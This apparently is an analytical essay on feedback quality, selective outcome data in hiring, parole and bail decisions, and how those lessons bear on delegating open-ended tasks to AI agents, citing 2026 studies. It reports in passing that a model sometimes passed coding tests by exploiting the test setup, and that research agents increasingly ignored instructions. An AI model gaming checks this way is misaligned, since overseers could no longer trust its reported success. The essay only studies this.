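The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is quick, clear and accurate, and wicked if it is delayed, ambiguous or distorted. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment, because they forecast every day and find out within 24 hours whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler cite research from the 1970s in which it rained on 90 percent of the days when forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. Emergency physicians learn how a patient does over the next few hours but seldom learn the long-term result. The patients who come back are also not typical of those they treated.

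Feedback can be quick and clear but still misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who seemed to have a knack for picking out patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he suspected. When they developed typhoid, it must have made him more confident in his judgment.

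A formula would not have exposed the physician's mistake. An analyst with the ward's records would have found that his suspicion predicted typhoid very well, because he was infecting the patients he suspected by touching their tongues. A formula can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. If a hospital gives less treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of them will die, and the formula will look more accurate. To find out whether reduced treatment contributed to the deaths, someone would have to treat some of those patients fully and see whether more survived.

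Feedback can also mislead more subtly. A shop manager who sells out of an item knows that demand exceeded the stock, but not by how much. Suppose monthly demand is equally often 80 and 120, and the manager starts by ordering 100. Sales will be 80 in some months and 100 in others, averaging 90. A manager who takes sales for demand will order 90 next, and average sales will fall to 85. The orders keep shrinking toward 80, although average demand is still 100. Larrick and Feiler report experiments in which people underestimated demand in this way even though they had been taught the basics of inventory management and had money at stake.

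People also limit their own feedback by sticking to one choice. A driver who always takes the same route home never learns how long another route would take.

Experts can partly escape a wicked environment by learning from other people's cases or simulated ones. Before medical students see many patients of their own, they study treatments that researchers tested on thousands. Pilots practice in simulators, where mistakes do little harm and the results are immediate. Medical knowledge often comes from analysts who had the records and the time to wait for outcomes.

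### Seeing only the people selected

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth examined why experience gives people so much confidence in poor judgments. One reason they gave is that a decision often determines which outcomes the decision maker sees. A manager learns how the people they hired turned out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

Suppose 200 people apply for 40 jobs, and 140 of them could do the work well. The table compares three managers.

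| Manager | Hired people who succeed | Rejected people who would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No skill at choosing | 28 of 40 (70%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| Some skill at choosing | 34 of 40 (85%) | 106 of 160 (66%) |
| No skill, but good training rescues half of the failures | 34 of 40 (85%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |

The first manager chooses no better than a lottery would, but sees more than two successes for every failure. The third manager sees exactly the same results as the second and could easily mistake the effect of the training for skill at judging talent. More experience won't correct either error, because the managers don't see the information in the last column.

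An analyst who derives a rule from such records faces a related problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes it for bail decisions, where the records show whether defendants returned to court only for those a judge released. De-Arteaga (2018) calls this an overlooked challenge for the research that found formulas better than people, including the work of Meehl, Dawes and Grove.

The records are most misleading when judges acted on information missing from them. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal history. The judge notices that 40 of them have family in the courtroom and releases only those 40, and 4 of them miss their court date. Of the other 60, 30 would have missed theirs. A formula fitted to the released defendants would predict a 10 percent risk for anyone with that record, but if the court relied on it to release all 100, 34 percent would miss their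 court date.

Selection can also make experts look worse than they are. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. The board released 84.7 percent of the prisoners and followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. In the year after release, about a quarter of the parolees failed, for example by committing a crime or absconding. None of the interviewers' risk ratings correlated with failure at more than 0.06, while a model using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules correlated at 0.22.

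The study tested the interviewers' ratings only on people they had approved, because the prisoners they considered most dangerous stayed in prison. Excluding those prisoners weakens the measured correlation between ratings and failure, but too little to explain the ratings' poor performance. If the ratings had followed a bell curve and correlated 0.30 with failure among all the prisoners, removing the worst-rated 15 percent would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.24. The effect can be much larger when an institution selects a small share of candidates.

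### Bail in New York City

The largest attempt to deal with missing outcomes is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of 758,027 defendants who came before judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to return to court. Judges released about 74 percent of the defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a program that combines many decision trees to predict the risk of missing court from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, then tested it on other defendants.

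Some of the results don't depend on any assumption about people in jail. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. If judges had special knowledge that these defendants were safe, that second rate should have been lower.

Comparing the judges with the program overall is harder, because the program would release some defendants whom the judges jailed, and there is no record of whether those defendants would have missed court. To get around this, the researchers used differences between judges in the same place and period. The courts assigned these judges similar defendants, but some judges were much stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the researchers can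 treat the ten whom the program ranks riskiest as jailed and count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. They then compare that number with the result for the strict judge's 80.

The table applies this method to groups of judges, each a fifth of the total. It compares them with the most lenient fifth.

| Judges | Increase in share jailed | Fall in missed appearances | Increase in share jailed that the program needs for the same fall | Fall the program achieves with the judges' increase |
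|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 2.8 points | 20.1% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 11.2 points | 49.8% |

The strictest judges therefore jailed about twice as many additional people as they needed to for the reduction they achieved. Unlike the program, they didn't simply start with the riskiest defendants and work down the list.

The study's best-known figures are larger and less certain. In a simulation where the program decided every case, missed appearances fell by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed appearances. To get these estimates, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records, which can be wrong, as the courtroom example above shows. The comparison between judges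 avoids this assumption, but it can only test jailing more people than lenient judges do, not releasing people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. It also depends on lenient and strict judges being about equally good at using what they see in court.

A judge might instead object to the criterion, which treats missing a hearing by a day the same as fleeing the state. A judge may also care more about violence, or about a defendant who would lose a job if jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these concerns. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the program could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities. They had no data on jobs or families, so the objection still holds for those concerns.

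The results also come from simulating a court that follows the program. Real judges could overrule it, and clinicians who could overrule a statistical rule usually lost some of its accuracy. The study does establish fairly well that New York's judges ranked defendants by risk much less accurately than a formula could. A model of the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency was part of the reason.

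Judges have little chance to improve, because their feedback is incomplete and one-sided. They may never learn that a defendant they released missed a hearing before another judge, but they will read about it in the newspaper if one commits a notorious crime. Nobody can tell them which of the people they jailed would have returned to court. A judge who responded to this feedback would become stricter over the years without necessarily becoming more accurate.

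### Living with slow or partial outcomes

An expert who waits years for outcomes learns almost nothing from them unless someone wrote down the original prediction. A written record prevents the expert from misremembering, but using it is closer to an analyst's work than to learning from experience. Seeing only some outcomes can be worse than seeing none, since a manager who sees mostly successes has a reason to feel skilled even if they aren't.

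An analyst can usually wait for delayed outcomes, though the rule may be out of date by the time it is finished. Missing outcomes are a more serious problem, because more records of the same kind don't fill the gap. A bank with a million loans on file still has no repayment data on the applicants it rejected. It could get some by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting the losses, but a court can't easily release dangerous defendants at random.

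Delayed feedback matters most to the person monitoring a rule. Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers will default within three years, and an economic change makes its formula unreliable. The first complete outcomes for loans made after the change will arrive three years later, and by then the bank will have been using the unreliable formula for three years. It can track payments missed in the first few months instead, but those are a different outcome and may not respond to the change in the same way.

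The rule's decisions can also hide its mistakes. If a court jails everyone above a certain score, it will learn that some low-scoring defendants were risky, but not that some high-scoring ones were safe. Kleinberg and colleagues could evaluate their program only because they could compare New York's lenient judges with its strict ones. That would have been impossible if every judge had used the same formula and cutoff.

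## Open-ended delegation to AI: which conditions hold and which are missing

A clerk scoring a parole file by Burgess's method had almost nothing to decide, because Burgess had already chosen the factors, the points and the outcome. In open-ended delegation, a person gives an AI system a goal and leaves it to choose the steps, and often to decide what counts as success. Suppose an official asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, to reduce reoffending among a state's parolees. The agent would have to choose which records to read, whether a missed appointment counts as reoffending, which measures to propose and when to stop.

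The conditions from the prediction studies still matter when people delegate open-ended tasks to AI, because choosing a step means predicting that it will help, as Grove and Meehl said of therapists. But these tasks require a long chain of predictions. An agent that picks one of 10 options at each of 20 steps can follow 10²⁰ paths, and no table of past cases could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Someone who sees only the final result also can't tell which step went wrong, just as the judges in Rorer and Goldberg's study couldn't tell which of 11 test scores had caused their errors.

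Mistakes can also accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of going right, independently of the others, and nobody fixes mistakes, the whole task succeeds about 36 percent of the time. If the agent catches and fixes four out of five mistakes, the figure rises to about 82 percent. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether someone or something can check the work along the way.

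### Four tasks compared

The table applies the five conditions to four tasks. The entries are rough judgments, not measurements. Predictability here means how well the information available before a step indicates whether the step will help. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

| Condition | Proving a theorem in Lean | Fixing software that has tests | Running a research project | Setting a public agency's policy |
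|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Low for famous open problems, higher for routine ones | Fairly high for ordinary faults | Low | Low |
| Fixed criterion | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since experts disagree about quality | Not if people disagree about the aims |
| Similar cases | Many theorems, but few like a famous open one | Many | Some, but the result has to be new | Few |
| Stability | Complete | High until the code changes | Moderate | Low, because people respond to the policy |
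| Outcome feedback | Fast and complete | Fast, but only on what the tests cover | Slow and noisy | Years late, and only on the policy chosen |

Each of the four tasks meets some conditions better than others. The theorem scores well on everything except predictability and close precedents, yet people have had great success giving such problems to AI. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a strong one can make up for a weak one.

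Parts of the same task also differ in which conditions they meet. A research project includes debugging code, which has a clear criterion and quick feedback, and choosing a question, which has neither. An agency's policy on restaurant inspections may depend on predicting which kitchens will fail, and the agency could have thousands of past inspections to learn from. A formula might make that prediction well, but it would not help anyone decide how much to inconvenience restaurants to prevent an illness.

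The software column includes the word "mostly" because tests cover only part of what a project needs. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites a finding that maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark. A change can pass the tests and still be hard to read or break something that nobody thought to test. Passing tests is therefore an imperfect proxy for good software, much as health costs were for health needs.

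### A reliable checker in place of similar cases

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

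There were no earlier correct proofs of the hypothesis to serve as a reference class for estimating how often a proof like this one holds up, and a mathematician's general impression of AI proofs would have been a poor guide. The checker made such estimates unnecessary because it tested the proof itself.

A checker also makes up for low predictability, by letting an agent fail many times. If each attempt independently has a probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

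1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts is correct is about 95 percent. A perfect checker would find a correct attempt whenever there was one. Without a checker, someone picking an attempt at random would still have only a 1 percent chance of getting a correct one.

The checker has to be very reliable when most attempts are wrong. In the next table, p is still 1 percent, and the checker is assumed to accept every correct attempt.

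| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| All of them (no checking) | 1% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| None | 100% |

If one attempt in 100 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt and one in 50 bad ones, about two-thirds of the attempts it accepts will be wrong. Making many attempts and keeping the best also requires that failures do no harm and use few resources. An AI agent can discard 299 failed proofs and lose only some computing time, but a government agency can't try out 300 policies on the public.

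Even with Lean, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement at the top of the file means what they call the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. They can do this because the statement is short, however long the proof is. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. That wasn't a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had wanted to settle for more than 160 years, but Lean wouldn't help an agent asked to "do some interesting mathematics" choose a question.

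### Training on automatically checked rewards

Similar cases still matter before an agent starts on a new problem, because developers use them to train it. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a model attempts each of many problems several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. One common version adjusts the model according to

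reward − average reward for the same problem

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts get an adjustment of +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time.

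Training a model on problems that a program can check meets most of the conditions for reliable statistical prediction. The checking program provides a fixed criterion, the problems and attempts supply many cases, and each outcome arrives within seconds or minutes. The rules of arithmetic also don't change over time. Bail records show only the outcome of the decision the judge made, but training can avoid this gap because a model can try several options on the same problem and the result of each can be recorded.

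Like Burgess's score, the model becomes skilled by fitting to recorded outcomes on a large scale. But it learns how to act instead of how likely an outcome is, and nobody can read its weights off a sheet of paper.

If this account is right, AI should have improved fastest where checking is easiest. The evidence mostly fits. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar speed-up on a fourth measure, in a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted, but it had only about a year of data on that measure from before models began to reason at length. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers also chose to concentrate on programming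 and mathematics, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the speed-up came from ease of checking and how much from their effort.

A model trained or tested this way can also satisfy the checker without doing the task. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed by exploiting the test setup instead of solving the task. A high success rate is weaker evidence of good work when the criterion is easier to satisfy in unintended ways.

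### Two research projects given to agents

Research questions usually have no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Because the findings were not yet public, the agents couldn't have learned them in training or looked them up. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model's new data no longer resemble the data it learned from, one of the drift problems that hospitals face. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

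The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power and internet access. They did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for clearer writing.

The graders rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, based on small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called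 the inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Lack of feedback can't explain these results, because the agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, set up to read like a conference referee, never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues also say the agents tracked time and money poorly and became increasingly likely to ignore instructions, such as length limits.

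Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer's record doesn't show it could serve as the missing checker for research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether it can recognize good research would require some good papers as well, just as testing a parole score requires men who kept the terms of parole as well as men who broke them.

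Human reviewers are also an imprecise criterion. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in scores was subjective and that a second review process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If half the variation in one committee's scores is unrelated to the papers' quality, even someone who knew that quality exactly could predict the scores with a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). Having the original authors grade the work avoids some of this noise, because they had spent months on the question.

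The evidence comes from only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't simply report that they had failed. The research team discloses as a possible bias that some members had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated the drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw most of the same faults, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them.

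The study also lacks the equal conditions that made Meehl's comparisons informative. No human researcher worked on the same question with the same six days and budget, and the papers that set the standard had taken months. The result shows that the agents fell short of publishable research, but not how their judgment compares with an expert's under the same conditions.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their coauthors, who study AI for a living, to predict what would happen. The median forecast was a 30 percent chance that the agents would write a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Eleven of the coauthors also answered a question about engineering, which is the easiest part of the work to check. Nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen.

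### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has far more cases to count because its researchers use agents throughout the working day. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the agents completed research tasks without human help. The table gives the figures as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

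| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% |

Ease of checking alone doesn't explain the last two rows. Code can be run and timed, yet the agents did much worse at writing it than at monitoring training runs. Monitoring involves the same few signals repeatedly, so the number of similar cases may matter more here than the ease of checking. The tasks probably also differ in difficulty, and the published rates aren't enough to separate these explanations.

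The figures cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, a selection problem like the one in bail records. If researchers keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the rates overstate how well agents would do on a random sample of the work. If researchers hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, the rates understate the improvement. METR had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. According to its progress report, some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do work without AI that they expected it to speed up.

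OpenAI's success rates also come from work that people had structured. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A researcher who defines a task has already supplied much of the criterion. People also still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company said in November that humans remain central to AI development.

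### METR's time horizons and tests of judgment

METR uses a statistical rule to summarize how long a task an agent can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

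1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at eight hours and β at 1, the agent would succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, but at 95 percent only for tasks of about 25 minutes. So a person who needs reliable work can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon.

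The curve is a statistical prediction. Its only cue is the time a task takes humans, and its reference class is METR's tasks. The cue has some weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10 percent under various assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3.

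That error is small compared with the gap between benchmarks and actual work that Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, Naam finds that the task length estimated from benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI's internal figures imply and 41 times what Google's imply. Naam estimated the benchmark lengths indirectly, by converting scores on a broader index into METR's hours. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because OpenAI has also reported that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check. A formula fitted to one set of tasks has lost accuracy on another, much as Epic's sepsis model did when it moved between hospitals.

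In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

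The second task shows that a question without a checkable answer can still have a criterion. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). A researcher can count how often a model agrees with such ratings, just as Yu and Kuncel scored predictions against supervisors' ratings. But this count would penalize a model that understood an argument better than the raters did.

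### Whether the gap is narrowing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study of the two research projects, so the essay and the study are not independent opinions.

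Performance on open-ended tasks is improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers.

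The evidence from the research projects is somewhat old because the agents used Opus 4.8. More reasoning helped even those agents. In trial runs without it, they skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders. In the later run, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its ideas on a dataset with real drift, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial examples.

There is good evidence that AI is weaker on open-ended work, but little evidence that it is falling further behind there. Whether a gap is growing can depend on the measure used. At OpenAI, agents' success rate was higher on two-to-four-hour tasks than on four-to-eight-hour tasks by 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October, but the ratio of the shorter tasks' rate to the longer tasks' rate fell from 1.8 to 1.3. No one has published comparable rates for verifiable and open-ended tasks over several years,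 and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Absent in principle or only unmeasured

Some of the gaps in the table would close if someone collected more data, and others would not. (Whether a gap favors human judgment is a separate question, since people lack the same information.)

**Fixed criterion.** In research, the criterion is more noisy than absent. If half the variation in one committee's scores is noise, the average of four independent committees could correlate up to about 0.89 with a paper's quality, compared with 0.71 for one. Using four committees is expensive but possible. In public policy, some parts of the criterion, such as how long people wait for a benefit, exist but are unmeasured. But if one group wants shorter waits for everyone and another wants more help for the poorest, an agent can't determine from measurements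 whose aim to pursue. There is then no fixed criterion, even in principle, until people with the authority to decide resolve the disagreement.

**Similar cases.** Organizations that delegate thousands of research tasks can record how each turned out, so building a table of cases mostly takes effort. The table will be least informative about the most original projects, because they resemble the others least. Many policies also have precedents. Hundreds of cities, for example, have changed their bus fares. A decision with no close precedent has no success rate to predict from, and collecting more records of other decisions won't provide one. A theory may help if it is as well supported as the mechanics used to design a new bridge.

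**Predictability.** Research must be partly unpredictable, because there would be little reason to run an experiment if the existing literature settled its result. There are few measurements of how unpredictable it is. A laboratory could measure this by having its agents and scientists record a prediction before every experiment, then scoring both groups. This would also show whether agents abandon good ideas too early, as the two research agents seem to have done.

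**Stability.** People change their behavior in response to a policy, so an agency can never count on past relations holding after it acts, though it can measure how much they shift. With delegation, companies also keep replacing the agents, a source of drift that Burgess didn't face. In October, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was twice OpenAI's March figure. A company can retest a new model on stored tasks within days, but only if the tasks have a criterion that a program or a patient expert can apply.

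Getting feedback on slow outcomes requires only waiting and keeping records, but feedback on the options nobody chose is harder to get. An agency with 200 local offices can try a new procedure in 100 of them, picked at random, and estimate its average effect. But a government that reforms its national pension system once, for everyone, can't observe how the same people would have fared under the old one.

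## From prediction studies to delegation: the argument premise by premise

Some people cite the prediction studies as a reason to hand decisions over to AI. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Formulas predict as well as experts or better on many kinds of task.
2. Experts lose because they are inconsistent and weigh cues poorly, and people have these faults in any task.
3. AI systems don't have these faults.
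4. The tasks that people delegate to AI are similar enough to the ones in the studies.

If all four are true, human judgment should give way to AI even when the goal is open-ended.

Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, comes close to defending the whole argument. In these remarks from a 2017 conference, he advised replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible", because people are so noisy that removing the noise is enough to improve on them. He predicted that AI would be "noise free" and saw no reason to set limits on what it could do. He didn't exempt decisions about what is worth wanting. He argued that a program that had observed someone's choices would make better choices for that person, just as a model of a clinician predicts better than the clinician.

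### Premise 1: formulas match or beat experts

This is true of the tasks in the comparison studies, provided that "match" is emphasized as much as "beat", since nearly half of the results in Grove's review were near-ties. In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako quote a stronger claim than the data support, from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein: "mechanical prediction is superior to people."

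The good average performance of formulas also doesn't show that any particular formula will do well. Recht points out that people can easily build a bad one by choosing uninformative cues, using too many, or handling missing data poorly. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that an organization should test its formula against its own staff before switching, but the decision would then rest on that test instead of the argument.

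### Premise 2: the human faults are general

Plenty of evidence shows that professionals are inconsistent. In a 2021 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases*, Kahneman describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by over 50 percent. In another study he describes, 208 federal judges set sentences for the same 16 crimes. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by about four years.

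Those figures come from comparing different people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared each bail judge's own decisions in pairs of similar cases and found that most judges made the same decision in 60 to 80 percent of the pairs. The cases weren't identical, so the judges may have had good reasons for some of the differences.

Removing the noise may not always be enough. In the lens model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, models of experts were barely more accurate than the experts, who knew things that the models left out. Inconsistency is widespread, but how much it reduces accuracy varies.

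The step from predictions to personal choices is weaker still. Goldberg could check his models of clinicians against diagnoses, but personal choices usually have no comparable record to check against. Someone who orders fish one week and chicken the next may simply like variety, and a program that always ordered fish would remove the noise but make worse choices for that person. Kahneman's idea works better for inconsistency that people would regret if they noticed it, as when a manager approves an expense on Monday and rejects an identical one on Friday.

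### Premise 3: AI systems lack these faults

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model usually isn't guaranteed to give the same answer to the same case. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the software should always take the most likely word. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran each model five times at that setting and found agreement of at least 95.5 percent.

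Other researchers measured consistency under more typical conditions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four models repeatedly judge 2,939 personal conflicts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models three times whether a reply to a post was persuasive. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had newer models compare pairs of research ideas in both orders.

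| Judgment | Model | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts, repeated | Most consistent of the four | 96.1% |
| Personal conflicts, repeated | DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% |
| Persuasive replies, three runs | GPT-5.5 | 89.8% |
| Persuasive replies, three runs | MiniMax-M2.5 | 58.5% |
| Research ideas, order swapped | GPT-5.6 Sol | at least 89.0% |
| Research ideas, order swapped | Claude Opus 4.8 | at least 80.3% |

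The inconsistency is concentrated in certain cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 models each clinical case ten times. Eleven of them made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. In the study of personal conflicts, the scenarios on which a model was inconsistent were also the ones where rewording tended to change its verdict.

Stability under rewording needs its own test, because a model can give identical answers on repeated runs and still change them when the prompt is reworded in irrelevant ways. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that one kind of stability can improve while the other worsens. In *JudgeSense* (2026), 25 models graded 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. The researchers compared each model's agreement across wordings with its agreement across identical runs, to separate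 the effect of wording from random variation. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested models on medical triage, in which they advise whether a patient needs to see a clinician. Rewriting the cases made the models substantially less accurate, even when the researchers counted only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. The physicians' accuracy changed by just 0.8 percentage points. Selecting cases this way favors the physicians, but the result still shows that the models were affected by changes that most physicians thought unimportant.

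Newer models are often more consistent. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal phrasing to texts, and any one kind of edit changed only about 2 percent of the most robust model's verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models each gave matching verdicts on at least 9 of 10 paraphrased pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

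AI systems are noisy, but they may be less noisy than people. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings varied about twice as much as the models'. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when models graded other models' answers, different models agreed with one another 76 percent of the time. That falls between the 66 and 81 percent agreement among people in two earlier studies. A model agreed with itself 86 percent of the time, but that figure is less comparable to the human ones, because two people can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent.

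For the argument to hold, the AI strictly needs only to be more accurate than the experts, even if its judgments are noisy. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested a system called Doctorina twice on 150 primary care cases. Its leading diagnosis was right both times or wrong both times in only 85.3 percent of the cases. In one of those runs, it was still right more often than the physicians' leading diagnosis, by 23.7 percentage points.

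Much less is known about the consistency of agents. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes that earlier repeatability studies in medicine scored single answers, such as a triage level, not the orders an agent places. In *JudgeSense*, a model was less consistent when it ran inside agent software than when researchers queried it directly. Small differences also add up over a long task, just as mistakes do, so two runs may take quite different steps. These differences may be harmless, since two different proofs can both be correct, but they make one successful run weaker evidence that the next will succeed.

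### Errors that repetition doesn't reveal

Premise 3 also covers poor weighting, and an AI system can be very consistent yet weigh information badly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested whether models endorse a judgment based on how common something is in a profession. Claude endorsed it in 61 percent of trials about a firefighter but in no more than 1 percent of those about a butcher or a construction worker. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, endorsed it in 44 percent of trials about the construction worker and none about the firefighter. People's rates varied much less, from roughly 36 to 42 percent across the three professions.

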